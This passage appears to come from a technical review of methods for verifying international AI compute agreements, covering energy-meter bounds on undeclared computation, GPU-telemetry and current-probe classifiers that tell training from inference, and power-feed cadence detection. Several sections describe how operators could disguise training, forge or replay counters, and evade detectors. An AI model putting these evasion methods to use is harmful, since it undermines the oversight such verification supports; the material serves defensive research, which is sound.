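
Re-execution helps because it measures the energy the declared work uses on the actual data. The operator can no longer run data that take little energy to process while the verifier allows for data that take more. The remaining 0.05 pJ is an assumed difference between the verifier's hardware and the operator's. Measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2–3%, which would correspond to a β\* of 0.29 to 0.32. If the verifier used a different manufacturer's chips and the difference grew to 0.2 pJ, β\* would be about 0.54. If the hardware matched perfectly, β\* would still be 0.26, all of it from the uncertainty about overhead.

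The re-execution would have to take place somewhere both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a data centre that reports only whether the declaration was correct. Assuring both sides that it would not leak the operator's code and data could require new hardware or very strict security.

**Re-execution adds little to what the meter shows unless the verifier knows the clock speed the operator used.** The verifier measures the work's energy use at its own clock speed, but the operator could have run the work at another. Suppose the work uses 2.19 pJ per operation in the verifier's test but would use 1.46 pJ at a slower clock speed. The uncertainty would then be 0.73 pJ instead of 0.05 pJ, and re-execution would reduce β\* only from 1.16 to 0.98.

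No method of observing the clock is ready for use against an uncooperative operator, so a verifier could not yet achieve the value of 0.34. The chip could authenticate its own clock records, but the verifier could not yet trust them. A data centre could lock its GPUs to one speed, but the verifier would need a way to confirm it. An antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock, because circuits emit radio waves at their switching frequency. Knowing the clock speed would also reveal the voltage, since each chip model has a set relation between the two.

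The fall to 0.071 comes from an assumption about the operator, not from a measurement of the site. Kimpson and colleagues argue that the hidden operations using the least energy are multiplications of zeros, which accomplish nothing and so pose no threat. They instead tested one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small language model, on real text. They converted its main matrix multiplications to int8 and left part of the work in fp16. Two versions of the layer used 2.54 and 3.21 pJ per additional operation, about five times as much as multiplying zeros in int8.

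An operator could probably find useful work that takes less energy per operation. Multiplying the int8 figure for zeros by 1.88, to account for the effect of data values, suggests that an additional int8 operation on realistic data would take roughly 1 pJ if the program does little besides multiply matrices. β\* after re-execution would then be about 0.18, two and a half times 0.071. Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that all useful computation takes as much energy as the two versions they tested.

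The last reduction, to 0.059, comes from excluding the lowest idle readings, which came from a GPU that had not yet started a program. A GPU that works throughout the period cannot be in that state. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of the remaining room for undeclared computation, and a trusted direct measurement of it would halve β\* to 0.030.

A verifier might instead assume that the hidden work is frontier training in fp16 or a similar 16-bit format. Kimpson and colleagues consider this reasonable because they do not think int8 is viable for training such a model from scratch. The assumption raises rᵤ to 0.76 pJ and lowers γ to 1, which gives a β\* of 0.66 with the meter and confirmed format, and 0.23 after re-execution at a known clock speed. It replaces the same value of rᵤ as the assumption about tested workloads, so a verifier can use only one of them.

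### Whether the values apply to other GPUs and meters

The formula applies to any chip, but the values come from seven A100s of the same model in one cluster. Newer GPUs can have different ranges and relative speeds. If a chip ran the hidden format four times as fast as the declared one, and everything else matched the A100, β\* would be 1.56.

Energy per operation also varies on newer chips. Liu and colleagues predicted the energy use of AI matrix programs on a B200. When they assumed a fixed energy per operation, their predictions differed from measurements by 5.9% on average and by as much as 25%. A model that included data movement and the measured voltage curve reduced the average error to 0.69%, but it needed detailed activity counts from the chip. The tests used ordinary programs and randomly generated data at the GPU's power limit, so they do not show how much an operator could deliberately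 change the energy per operation.

Liu and colleagues also found that the two halves of a B200 can run at different speeds, because one has more working cores and less power for each core. A verifier would then need more than one clock reading per GPU. Data values can still affect a program's speed on the newer B300, so *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) uses the same random distribution of values when comparing programs on it.

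Using the GPU's built-in counter is another limitation, even in a laboratory. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for it on the A100, so the 5% allowance comes from the documentation for much older GPUs. No documentation shows whether the counter has the gaps in coverage that *Part-time Power Measurements* found in the A100's power readings. These gaps should matter little for tests that repeat one calculation steadily. An off-chip meter would avoid the problem, but it would also record power-conversion losses and cooling, which widen the overhead range.

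### What this means for a shared site

Kimpson and colleagues give no limit on undeclared computation for a shared site, where many GPUs are behind the same meter. Each GPU has its own spare time, and the operator can choose how to divide the declared work among them.

Extending the formula to two GPUs shows that sharing a meter can let an operator hide more work. Suppose two A100s have the measured ranges, and one does declared work at half its capacity while the other does none. If each has its own meter, the operator could hide 1.0 machine's worth of work on the first, which runs out of time before it uses up its energy allowance. The operator could hide another 0.26 on the second, the amount the overhead range allows, for a total of 1.26. If the GPUs share a meter, the operator could use the first GPU's leftover energy allowance on the second, which has time to spare, and the total would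 rise to 1.59.

One tenant's declared work can therefore hide another tenant's undeclared work on a different server. Metering each server separately would limit this, even if the verifier learned nothing new about energy per operation.

A meter further up the supply also adds overhead, because its reading includes cooling and other shared loads. The eight-A100 servers that Patel and colleagues measured drew up to 5,700 watts, or about 710 per GPU. If the verifier's estimate of the shared loads were uncertain by 5% of that power, the overhead range would grow by about 36 watts per GPU. This would raise β\* after re-execution at a known clock speed from 0.34 to about 0.55, cancelling much of the benefit of re-execution.

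The calculation also requires a declaration of all computation behind the meter. If an ordinary tenant does not declare its work, the verifier cannot distinguish that work from computation the operator is trying to hide. Re-execution would require programs and data from tenants who may have no connection to frontier AI and may not want to share them. A monitor could avoid much of this by metering only the servers that a declared AI developer rents in full, but it would then need some assurance about the rest of the site.

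β is a fraction of capacity, so the same value allows more hidden work at a larger site. At peak speed, 10,000 A100s could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ fp16 operations in 90 days. If each had the measured ranges, a meter and a confirmed format would leave room for about 1.6 × 10²⁵ hidden fp16 operations, which exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Re-execution at a known clock speed would reduce this to about 5.6 × 10²⁴, but a site twice as large would still have room for a hidden run above the threshold.

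## Telling training from inference with sensors on or near the GPU

A limit on undeclared computation applies to both training and inference, because a GPU can use the same energy for either. Researchers have tried to tell the two apart using the GPU's built-in sensors and a probe clamped around its power cables. Both methods work well when no one is trying to disguise the workload.

### Why training and inference differ

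Inference passes data once through the model's layers to produce an output. This is called the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each of the model's parameters (the numbers it learns) contributed to the error, and an optimiser update, which changes the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on a text takes about three times as much computation as running only the forward pass on it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, regard this as a physical constraint that no disguise can remove. But the constraint applies to energy per token, and an outside observer doesn't know how many tokens a GPU has processed. Training on one million tokens could use the same energy as inference on three million.

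A GPU's power level is also a weak clue to whether it is training or running inference. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) reports that a GPU draws 80–90% of its rated power while processing a prompt and 40–60% while generating an answer, and inference servers usually mix the two. A GPU handling many long prompts can therefore draw about as much power as one used for training. Rahman and Tajdari tested a related measure, the number of operations per byte fetched from memory, on an H100. Of 286 set-ups that did no training, 101 fell within the range typical of training.

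Power levels also depend on the manufacturer. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) found that generating answers used 50–60% of rated power on the A100 and H100, about 80% on AMD's MI300, and 100% on a Cerebras chip, which used the same power to process prompts. A classifier that relies on power levels measured on NVIDIA chips could fail on others.

Changes in power over time are more informative. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) contrasts the regular rhythm of a large training run with inference, where the server adds and removes requests at every step and the power varies irregularly. Even a single GPU that exchanges no data with others shows a pattern during training, because the optimiser update mostly moves data in and out of memory and draws less power than the forward and backward passes around it.

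Training also needs more memory than inference. According to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), a common training set-up uses 2 bytes per parameter for the model, 2 for the gradients and 12 for the optimiser state. A model with 70 billion parameters would need about 1,120 gigabytes for training and 140 for inference, plus working memory in both cases. A verifier who doesn't know the model's size can't conclude much from how full the memory is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests checking whether the stored parameters keep changing, and says this should be feasible within three years. It advises against using number format to identify training, because some developers already train large models in 8-bit formats.

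Training a large model on many servers also produces heavy network traffic at every step. In a training benchmark on *SAKURAONE*, a cluster for developing language models, communication took 16.4% of each step on 32 servers and 19.3% on 64. Inference with a large model also requires communication between several GPUs, but these often fit in one server or a few.

### The MIT Supercloud challenge

Early work on recognising workloads aimed to help clusters run more efficiently. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released records of 3,430 labelled jobs from a cluster of V100 GPUs. The challenge was to identify the type of neural network in each job from 60 seconds of readings by seven GPU sensors, which covered power, temperature, memory and how busy the GPU was.

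The paper's best result came from a random forest, a program that builds many decision trees from examples and takes a majority vote. It used 28 numbers describing how much each sensor's readings varied and how closely the different sensors' readings moved together. With samples from the middle of a job, it picked the right one of 26 network designs 93.02% of the time. With samples from the start, its accuracy was about 82%, possibly because loading data looks similar whatever the model.

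Every labelled job was a training job, so the challenge didn't test whether sensor data could distinguish training from inference. The 93% figure may also overstate accuracy. A job on several GPUs contributed several samples with the same label, and Tang and colleagues do not report keeping those samples together when they split the data for learning and testing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) cites a later result of 95% accuracy across ten designs on the same data, but cautions that frontier workloads in a commercial data centre may behave differently.

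### Once-a-second readings from the GPU

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a monitor can tell that a GPU is training a model. Once a second, they read nine of the counters that NVIDIA's GPUs report through NVML. These counters cover power, temperature, memory in use, the activity and clock speeds of the processor and memory, and data traffic to and from the host.

The study included 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and scientific simulation. 421 of the training runs were designed to look like something else. A random forest classified 30-second windows using 166 features, including averages, repeating patterns and how quickly the memory filled up.

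The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of these windows as training or not training, which is the paper's main result. It recognised 98.90% of the training windows and mistook 3.06% of the others for training. Rahman and Tajdari introduce the 98.2% figure as a result for undisguised work, but it covers 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must include disguised ones. All windows from a run stayed together, so the classifier was not tested on runs it had learned from, though it could have learned from other runs with the same disguise.

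Rahman and Tajdari ran a harder test with 20 families of disguises, developed over five rounds, that varied the load, used less memory, imitated other programs or mixed training with inference. They trained the classifier on other families before testing it on one it had not seen. It detected an average of 95.2% of the disguised training across 18 families. In the other two, the evader knew how the classifier worked, and detection was 43% and 87%, the source of the often-quoted range of 43–87%. The average across all 20 was 92.2%. Once the classifier had seen examples from a family, it caught all the training disguised that way, but a real verifier would have examples only of disguises that someone had already discovered.

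Spreading training over several GPUs in a server did not help hide it, as the classifier caught at least 99.6% of these cases. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to traffic between the GPUs, but none of the nine counters measures that traffic, so any effect must have been indirect. They tested nothing larger than one eight-GPU server, whereas a frontier run uses thousands of GPUs.

For undisguised work, the classifier was at least 99.4% accurate even on a GPU model missing from its examples, provided those examples came from a range of hardware. When they came from a single consumer GPU, accuracy on data-centre GPUs often fell below 50%.

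On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared NVML's readings of GPU power with a smart plug's readings at the wall. The rest of the computer drew 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180–230 watts with several of the disguises, because they kept the CPU busy. A verifier with both readings could treat an unusually large difference between them as a warning sign, at least until evaders learned to avoid it.

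### A current probe on the GPU's power cables

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a measurement that does not rely on the GPU's own reporting. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in the magnetic field around a cable, onto the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. They recorded its signal about 10 million times a second for five seconds at a time. The coil responds only to changes faster than about 34 cycles per second, so it cannot measure how much energy the GPU uses, and counting operations would still require an ordinary meter.

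The 930 recordings covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each doing inference and three kinds of training, along with 25 non-AI workloads. The classifier used 30 features, most of which described how the signal was spread across frequencies. One random forest classified the work as AI or non-AI, and another classified it as training or not.

The classifier correctly labelled 97% of five-second recordings as training, inference or non-AI when it had not seen the model before. Answering "training" every time would have scored 54.8%. Very fast sampling was unnecessary. Accuracy was still 94.6% with one in 256 readings, because most of the useful signal lies below 20,000 cycles per second.

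Gargiulo and Kulp then made another 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. In the four models for which they report the slowdown, the disguises cut training tokens per second by 28.1% to 69.3% compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model. For three of the disguises, a classifier trained only on the other disguises caught at least 99% of the disguised training. Detection was 48–88% for the fourth, which hid a light form of fine-tuning among a large amount of inference.

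That range is a 95% confidence interval for one disguise across 17 models, whereas Rahman and Tajdari's similar range of 43–87% spans the averages of two families. Gargiulo and Kulp also quote the telemetry paper's 98.2% as its result on unseen disguises, but the paper reports 92.2% for those.

An extra rule that checked for the brief dip in power during the optimiser update raised detection of the fourth disguise to 98–100%. But the rule was designed with this disguise in mind, so its success is little evidence about untested disguises. It also caused some additional false alarms on recordings not used to calibrate it. The disguise matters less for frontier thresholds than the detection rate suggests, because it changes only a small fraction of the parameters. This is useful for adapting a finished model but restricts what the model can learn.

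Ordinary use would differ from the experiment in ways that could affect the 97%. The inference recordings covered only prompt processing, not the generation of answers. Every training recording contained at least one complete optimiser update, and for three models Gargiulo and Kulp shortened the training step to fit it into the recording. If a large run took longer than five seconds per step, some recordings would contain no update. All the data came from a single GPU, so the recordings lack the pauses in which GPUs exchange results.

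### Who controls the readings, and how many sensors it takes

Every recent NVIDIA GPU provides telemetry that is very easy to collect but hard to trust. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a host with administrator privileges can reset, forge or suppress the counters. An operator could replay earlier inference readings while training a model. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their results depend on counters that the operator cannot alter, signed transmission to the verifier, and protected monitoring software.

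When an honest operator wants to check its tenants, Rahman and Tajdari assume that the tenant controls its own programs but not the host. That assumption may fail when the tenant's VM controls the GPU driver, because NVML gets its readings through the driver. The operator would then depend on the server's management controller, which may offer fewer counters or slower updates.

Monfared and colleagues propose a method that does not rely on the counters. The verifier sends the GPU calculations of known difficulty and times the answers, which arrive late if the GPU is busy with other work. This could reveal that a supposedly idle GPU is in use, but not whether it is training. The test calculations also use power and slow down legitimate work.

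Because a probe belongs to the verifier, the operator can change its reading only by changing the computation or physically tampering with the probe. However, the verifier needs access to every GPU. Sastry and colleagues' example cluster of 20,000 H100s would need 20,000 probes, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody moved them. The tested H200 was a plug-in card with its own power cables, but most large training servers mount their GPUs on a shared board, where there may be no separate cable to clamp. Kimpson and colleagues expect verifiers to get this kind of access only rarely, so they look for training at the rack or the building's power feed instead.

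Sampling could reduce the number of probes. If a hidden run used 2,000 of the 20,000 GPUs, probes on 50 randomly chosen GPUs would have a 99.5% chance of covering at least one GPU in the run. But an operator who knew where the probes were could keep the run off those GPUs, so the verifier would have to move the probes often or hide their locations. None of these experiments tested such a scheme.

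### How many alarms would be false

Most of the alarms from a classifier that is right 97% of the time can still be false if large training runs are rare. How rare they are depends on whether the verifier counts jobs or GPU time. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* covers six months of jobs on two clusters used to develop language models. Pretraining, which builds a model from scratch, accounted for 0.9% of GPU jobs on one cluster but 69.5% of its GPU time. On the other, the figures were 3.2% and 94.0%. *SAKURAONE* reports a similar imbalance, with jobs on 17 or more servers accounting for 3.3% of all jobs but 73.3% of GPU time.

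Suppose a test recognises 97% of large training runs and wrongly flags 3% of other workloads. These rates are assumptions, since an overall accuracy of 97% does not determine either one. The table applies them to 10,000 jobs or GPU-hours. The general cloud in the table is hypothetical and has one large training run per 1,000 jobs.

| What the verifier tests | Large training | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
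|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs on the first development cluster | 90 | 87 | 297 | 23% |
| Jobs in a general cloud | 10 | 10 | 300 | 3% |
| GPU-hours on the first development cluster | 6,950 | 6,742 | 92 | 99% |

An inspector who followed up alarms job by job would spend most of the time on innocent customers, even on a cluster where pretraining uses most of the electricity. The same test looks excellent when its results are counted in GPU-hours instead of jobs.

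The example also assumes that the classifier recognises only large training runs, but it recognises training of any size, so even a perfect one would flag a student fine-tuning a small model. The verifier could avoid this by ignoring small jobs. If 3.3% of jobs use 17 or more servers, as on SAKURAONE, the verifier would test only 330 of the 10,000, and a 3% error rate could produce at most about ten false alarms. This works as long as the job sizes are accurate and nobody has split a large run into small jobs.

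Continuous monitoring would further increase the number of false alarms. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so at Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate of 3.06%, one GPU running only inference would trigger about 88 false alarms a day. A monitor could raise an alarm only when most windows over several hours are classified as training. That would remove occasional errors but not persistent ones, because a workload that resembles training in one window may resemble it all day. It is unknown how often this happens in a commercial cloud. Rahman and Tajdari say they did not test inference for many simultaneous users, which is a large part of what commercial GPUs do.

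### From labelled GPUs to one tenant's run

Both classifiers label individual GPUs or servers, not whole training runs. If 3,000 GPUs are labeled "training", they could belong to one large run or to hundreds of small ones. The verifier could tell which from the operator's placement log, if it trusts the log.

Without the log, a verifier might check whether the GPUs' power rises and falls together. It should if they are in one synchronised run, because they start and finish each step together, while GPUs in unrelated runs would not stay in step. Once-a-second telemetry is probably too slow to show this when steps last about a second. The probe is fast enough, but the verifier would need probes with closely synchronised clocks on many GPUs. Gargiulo and Kulp used only one GPU, so they could not test the idea.

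Network traffic could also show which GPUs are working on the same job, but ordinary switch counters are too coarse to separate jobs. On SAKURAONE, the counters added up all the traffic in a section of the cluster, so a six-server job running alongside a larger one inflated the larger job's apparent traffic.

Identifying which accounts are working together is even harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises verifiers to assume that one actor may be coordinating the workloads of many customers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists detecting workloads split across accounts, providers or clusters as an unsolved problem. Even a reliable training-or-inference label for each GPU would only narrow the search for coordinated accounts.

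Some GPUs in a training run may be correctly labelled "inference". In reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training language models, the model generates many answers and then learns from the ones that score well. Developers often generate the answers on separate GPUs, which never perform a backward pass. A monitor that counted only GPUs labelled "training" would miss them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more generally that the signatures of training and inference may become harder to tell apart as the two converge.

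### What other tenants would reveal

To find one developer's run in a shared cloud, a monitor has to classify everyone else's work too. Rahman and Tajdari call their telemetry privacy-preserving because it contains no model parameters, training data or program code, but the MIT Supercloud results show that similar readings can identify which of 26 network designs a tenant is training. A competitor might value that information, and a hospital or law firm might object to an outsider knowing when and how heavily it uses its models.

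More frequent measurements can expose more about a model and its users. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical emissions to recover a network's design and parameters. Other attacks reconstructed users' text by observing which parts of a model processed it. These attacks have their own requirements, and a probe on a power cable would not necessarily reveal as much. Still, recordings at 10 million readings a second would be a tempting target for attackers.

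A monitor can collect or retain less data. The probe's classifier lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when it kept one reading in 256. A sealed device beside the GPU could classify each recording, send out only the label and delete the recording, although an inspector could not then re-examine the data behind a disputed alarm. The verifier could also exclude most tenants by monitoring only jobs above a certain size. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that providers can already make coarse classifications from their billing data, which would let them apply this filter without installing new sensors on small customers' machines.

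## Detecting training from a facility's power feed

Probing every GPU at a large site would take thousands of sensors, but the site may have only a few power feeds. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues investigated whether a single meter on such a feed could reveal a large training run. The meter can record the training cadence of a run that spans thousands of GPUs, although it cannot isolate any one of them.

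The method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings when the operator made no attempt to hide the training. However, the readings were simulated, and one run took up 90% of the AI load.

### Ko and Zhu's model of training power

The simulation of training comes from Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, who built it to study whether AI data centres could set off oscillations in power grids. The model expresses the cadence as the number of training steps per second, in hertz (Hz). It picks a value between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz for each run and then varies the length of each step:

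step length = 1 / [f₀ × (1 + ξ)].

Here f₀ is the run's cadence and ξ (xi) is a random error, typically about 10%, that the model draws separately for each step. Computing takes 55% to 80% of the step, and then power falls by about 30% while the GPUs exchange results. Power also varies randomly by smaller amounts in both phases. Fine-tuning jobs follow the same pattern at a slower 0.3 to 0.7 Hz, but their power falls by about 80%.

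Ko and Zhu assign 90% of the site's AI load to one main training run, 5% to smaller training runs and 5% to fine-tuning. They call this split an educated estimate, based on the growth of frontier training and on discussions with data-centre developers. They leave out inference because they expect it to run on separate, lower-power equipment, but this is often not the case in a shared cloud.

Ko and Zhu could check the model only by comparing the shape of its output with published power records. Researchers at Amazon's cloud division and Meta reviewed it and found it consistent with their experience. The 30% figure may understate the drop in some runs. Patel and colleagues measured drops of 25% to 80% of the GPUs' rated power, and *EasyRider* gives 80% for the H100, which would cut the draw of a job on 50,000 GPUs from 35 megawatts to 7. The swing depends on GPUs having to wait for each other.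 When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on a single A100, the training cadence changed the GPU's 370-watt draw by only a few watts.

There is some evidence that the swings reach the site level. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that they add up across a data centre when one pretraining job holds most of its GPUs. But detailed public records are scarce, and *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes the absence of real-world data on these fluctuations.

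### Why the cadence drifts

Software can break a power record down into waves of different frequencies, producing a spectrum in which a steady cadence appears as a narrow peak, or line. The random errors in Ko and Zhu's model widen this line but don't shift its centre, because they average out over many steps.

The centre also moves in real runs, because every step has to wait for the slowest GPU and one slow component therefore slows the whole run. Kimpson and colleagues cite measurements in which overheated GPUs, busy CPUs and congested network links cut training speed by tens of per cent, for anything from tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over the day also shifted the speed of Meta's Llama 3 training by 1–2%.

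They therefore added drift to the model. The main run's cadence wanders from its average and gradually returns, with each departure lasting around 50 steps. They tested drifts with a standard deviation of up to 1.5 Hz, equal to the fastest cadence in the model.

They also had to build their own model of inference, since Ko and Zhu have none. It combines a constant load with irregular fluctuations from generating answers and short bursts from processing prompts. They deliberately made it noisy, so inference fluctuates more strongly than training in the relevant frequency range but has no distinct spectral line. The model follows the published behaviour of inference software, but they have not checked it against power measurements.

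### How the detector follows the cadence

The detector adapts a technique from passive sonar and from searches for gravitational waves, which also look for a faint tone whose frequency wanders. It works on a five-minute record with 20 power readings a second:

1. Subtract the average power, so that only the fluctuations remain.
2. Cut the record into 16-second frames. Each overlaps half of the previous one, which gives 36 frames, eight seconds apart.
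3. Calculate each frame's spectrum, which gives the strength of the fluctuations at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, spaced 0.0625 Hz apart.
4. Divide each strength by the frame's median and take the natural logarithm. The result is the frequency's contrast. It is 0 for a frequency at the median and 2.3 for one that is ten times stronger.
5. Choose one frequency in each frame so that the resulting path has high contrast and moves slowly.

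The score of the best path is

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ × Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ].

N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the position of the chosen frequency in frame j, counted in steps of 0.0625 Hz, and L is the contrast at that frequency. The penalty λ is 1. The detector adds up the contrast along each path, subtracts one point for every frequency step the path takes between frames, and divides by the number of frames. It reports the highest score.

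Suppose a run has a line at 0.94 Hz with a contrast of 2.0, and in one frame random noise at 1.5 Hz reaches 2.8. Jumping to the noise and back would add 0.8 points to the path's score but subtract 18, so the best path stays on the line. If the line moved by one frequency step per frame, following it would subtract one point each time and leave an average score of about 1.0.

There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without testing them all, by keeping only the best path to each of the 23 frequencies in each frame. The best longer path has to extend one of these, so each new frame takes only 529 (23 × 23) comparisons.

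Even a record with no training has a best path through chance peaks in the noise. The detector therefore reports training only if V exceeds a threshold, which Kimpson and colleagues set so that 1% of simulated records without the main run would trigger a false alarm. The threshold was about 0.91, and an example record of inference scored 0.73.

### Detection rates when nobody is hiding

The main test used 200 simulated records with a main training run and 200 in which inference replaced it. Both kinds of record also contained four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which together made up 10% of the load. The Viterbi detector caught every main run at drifts of up to 0.4 Hz, 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz.

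A simpler test that looks for a strong peak at a fixed frequency did almost as well when there was no drift, and caught 98% of runs. Its detection rate fell to 59% at a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz, because the drift spread the line's power over many frequencies. A near-ideal test that knew the average spectra of both kinds of record caught every run at every drift. The Viterbi detector, which does not need those spectra, was therefore within four percentage points of the best possible result.

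The 1% false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rates. It is based on two false alarms in the 200 records without the main run, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.3% and 3.6%. It also applies only to facilities that resemble the simulation. In practice, Kimpson and colleagues would set the threshold using a facility's own records from periods known to be free of training, or artificial records derived from the data. The first option requires the verifier to be sure that nobody was training at the time.

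Some honest training runs may have cadences too slow for the detector. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical training cadence at 0.1 to 1 Hz, but the detector's search starts at 0.3 Hz. A verifier could search lower frequencies but would need longer frames, because a 16-second frame contains fewer than two cycles at 0.1 Hz.

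### What kind of meter the method needs

Kimpson and colleagues repeated the test with slower meters and with meters that average the power over a longer time.

| Readings per second | Averaging time | Runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 20 | None | Nearly 100% |
| 1 | None | 33% |
| 0.5 | None | No better than chance |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |

The meter therefore has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. If a load rises and falls once a second, a meter that also reads once a second measures it at the same point in every cycle, so the load looks constant. Averaging each reading over a full second also hides the variation, because every average covers one complete cycle.

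An ordinary billing record is far too coarse for this, because a 15-minute total covers 900 cycles of a 1 Hz cadence and hides the rise and fall within them. The control systems that utilities use to supervise the grid are also too slow. Chatterjee and colleagues report that these systems typically update every one to five seconds.

Many utilities already have faster instruments called phasor measurement units, which report 30 to 120 times a second. The international standard requires them to measure fluctuations accurately up to 2 or 5 Hz, depending on the type, which covers the detector's whole range. If a utility has one at a data centre's grid connection, a suitable record may already exist, but the verifier would need access to it and a reason to trust it.

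The meter must take at least two readings a second. At that rate, a cadence above 1 Hz appears at a false, lower frequency (1.3 Hz looks like 0.7 Hz), where the detector can still find the line. A meter that filters out fluctuations too fast for it to record would remove these cadences, so it would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the full range.

Without such a filter, unrelated oscillations can also appear at false frequencies. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a cryptocurrency-mining site in Texas whose power oscillated by 50 megawatts at about 23 Hz in 2024. A phasor measurement unit reporting 30 times a second showed a 25-megawatt oscillation at about 7.5 Hz. A meter taking two instantaneous readings a second would show a 23 Hz oscillation at 1 Hz, in the middle of the training range. A faster meter with a filter would be safer.

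The wiring between the chips and the meter can also suppress certain frequencies. Removing half the signal around the cadence made almost no difference in the simulation, but removing 90% or more at 1.0 to 1.2 Hz cut detection to between 45% and 63%.

### Watching for a full day

A frontier training run lasts for weeks or months, so the verifier can take longer than five minutes to decide. If each five-minute window could trigger an alarm by itself, a 1% false-alarm rate per window would mean about three false alarms per site per day.

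Kimpson and colleagues instead combine the windows. They compare each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated windows without the main run and turn the result into a factor:

factor = 1 / (2√p),

where p is roughly the share of those 5,000 windows that scored at least as high. A middling window gives a factor of 0.71, one at the edge of the top 1% gives 5, and one that beats all 5,000 gives about 35. The test multiplies the factors together as the day goes on and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. Two windows in a row that beat all 5,000 would be enough.

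Without the main run, the factors average about 1, so their product rarely grows large. If the windows' errors are independent, the chance of the product ever reaching 1,000 is at most 0.1%, however long the verifier watches. The simulation produced three false alarms in 2,000 days without the main run, which is consistent with that limit. At a real site, a background load that resembles training for weeks would break the assumption of independence.

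The researchers then tested eight types of strategy for hiding a run from the Viterbi detector, at 46 settings in total. The detector still caught at least 95% of five-minute windows at 43 of the settings, while the fixed-frequency tests missed a large share under seven of the eight types. One type often defeated the detector, and its strongest form hid 73% of windows.

Of 200 simulated runs using that strongest form, the combined test still caught 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within 24 hours. Watching for longer would not catch all of the remaining 26, because the factors did not grow on average for 25 of them.

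This way of hiding also makes training less efficient. In an experiment on a language model with 30 million parameters, concealed training took 93% more compute to reach the same prediction error, or 81% more after the researchers tuned the settings separately for honest and concealed training. With a 93% increase, a run that would normally take 10²⁵ operations would need about 1.9 × 10²⁵, and correspondingly more chips and electricity. Whether the increase would be similar for a frontier model is unknown, and there may be better strategies that the researchers did not test.

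### Finding one run at a shared site

In the main test, the detector has to distinguish a site where one training run makes up 90% of the AI load from a site where inference makes up 90%. A verifier monitoring a shared cloud would often face a harder problem, in which one tenant's training run is a small part of the load and other customers' inference is most of it.

Kimpson and colleagues also lowered the main run's share to as little as 20%, and the detector still caught every run. This is weaker evidence for shared sites than it appears, because the share that the main run gave up went to other training and fine-tuning jobs, while the records without the main run still consisted mostly of inference. The test shows that the detector can distinguish a site running mostly training from one running mostly inference.

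The detector may not have followed the main run, because a fine-tuning job could produce a line as strong as the main run's. When the main run takes 20% of the load, each of the four smaller training runs and four fine-tuning jobs takes about 10%. The main run's power drops by 30% in every step, a swing of about 6% of the site's peak AI load. A fine-tuning job's power drops by 80%, a swing of about 8%.

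Ko and Zhu found a related effect in their grid simulations. As they cut the main run's share from 90% to 60% and added more small jobs, the fluctuations near 1 Hz shrank and those near 0.5 and 1.8 Hz grew. 1.8 Hz is just outside the detector's range.

A separate test by Kimpson and colleagues more closely resembles a shared site. A training run accounted for half of the metered load, and unrelated work accounted for the rest. Three classifiers, two of which use the Viterbi score along with other measures, detected the training run in all 200 records. The paper reports no test of a smaller training run where most of the other load is inference.

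A rough calculation suggests that the result would depend on how independently the other customers' servers fluctuate. The strength of the run's line in the spectrum grows with the square of its share of the load. If the rest of the load comes from M equal groups of inference servers that fluctuate independently, their fluctuations partly cancel, and the line's strength relative to them is proportional to

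M × (run's share)² / (inference share)².

The value is 1 when the run and one inference group split the load equally. If the run accounts for 10% of the load and a single inference group for 90%, the value is only 1/81, and the line would probably disappear in the noise. If 100 independent groups made up that 90%, the value would be about 1.2. A run could therefore be easier to detect among many unrelated customers than alongside one big inference service. The formula ignores other training jobs, whose lines would not average out in this way.

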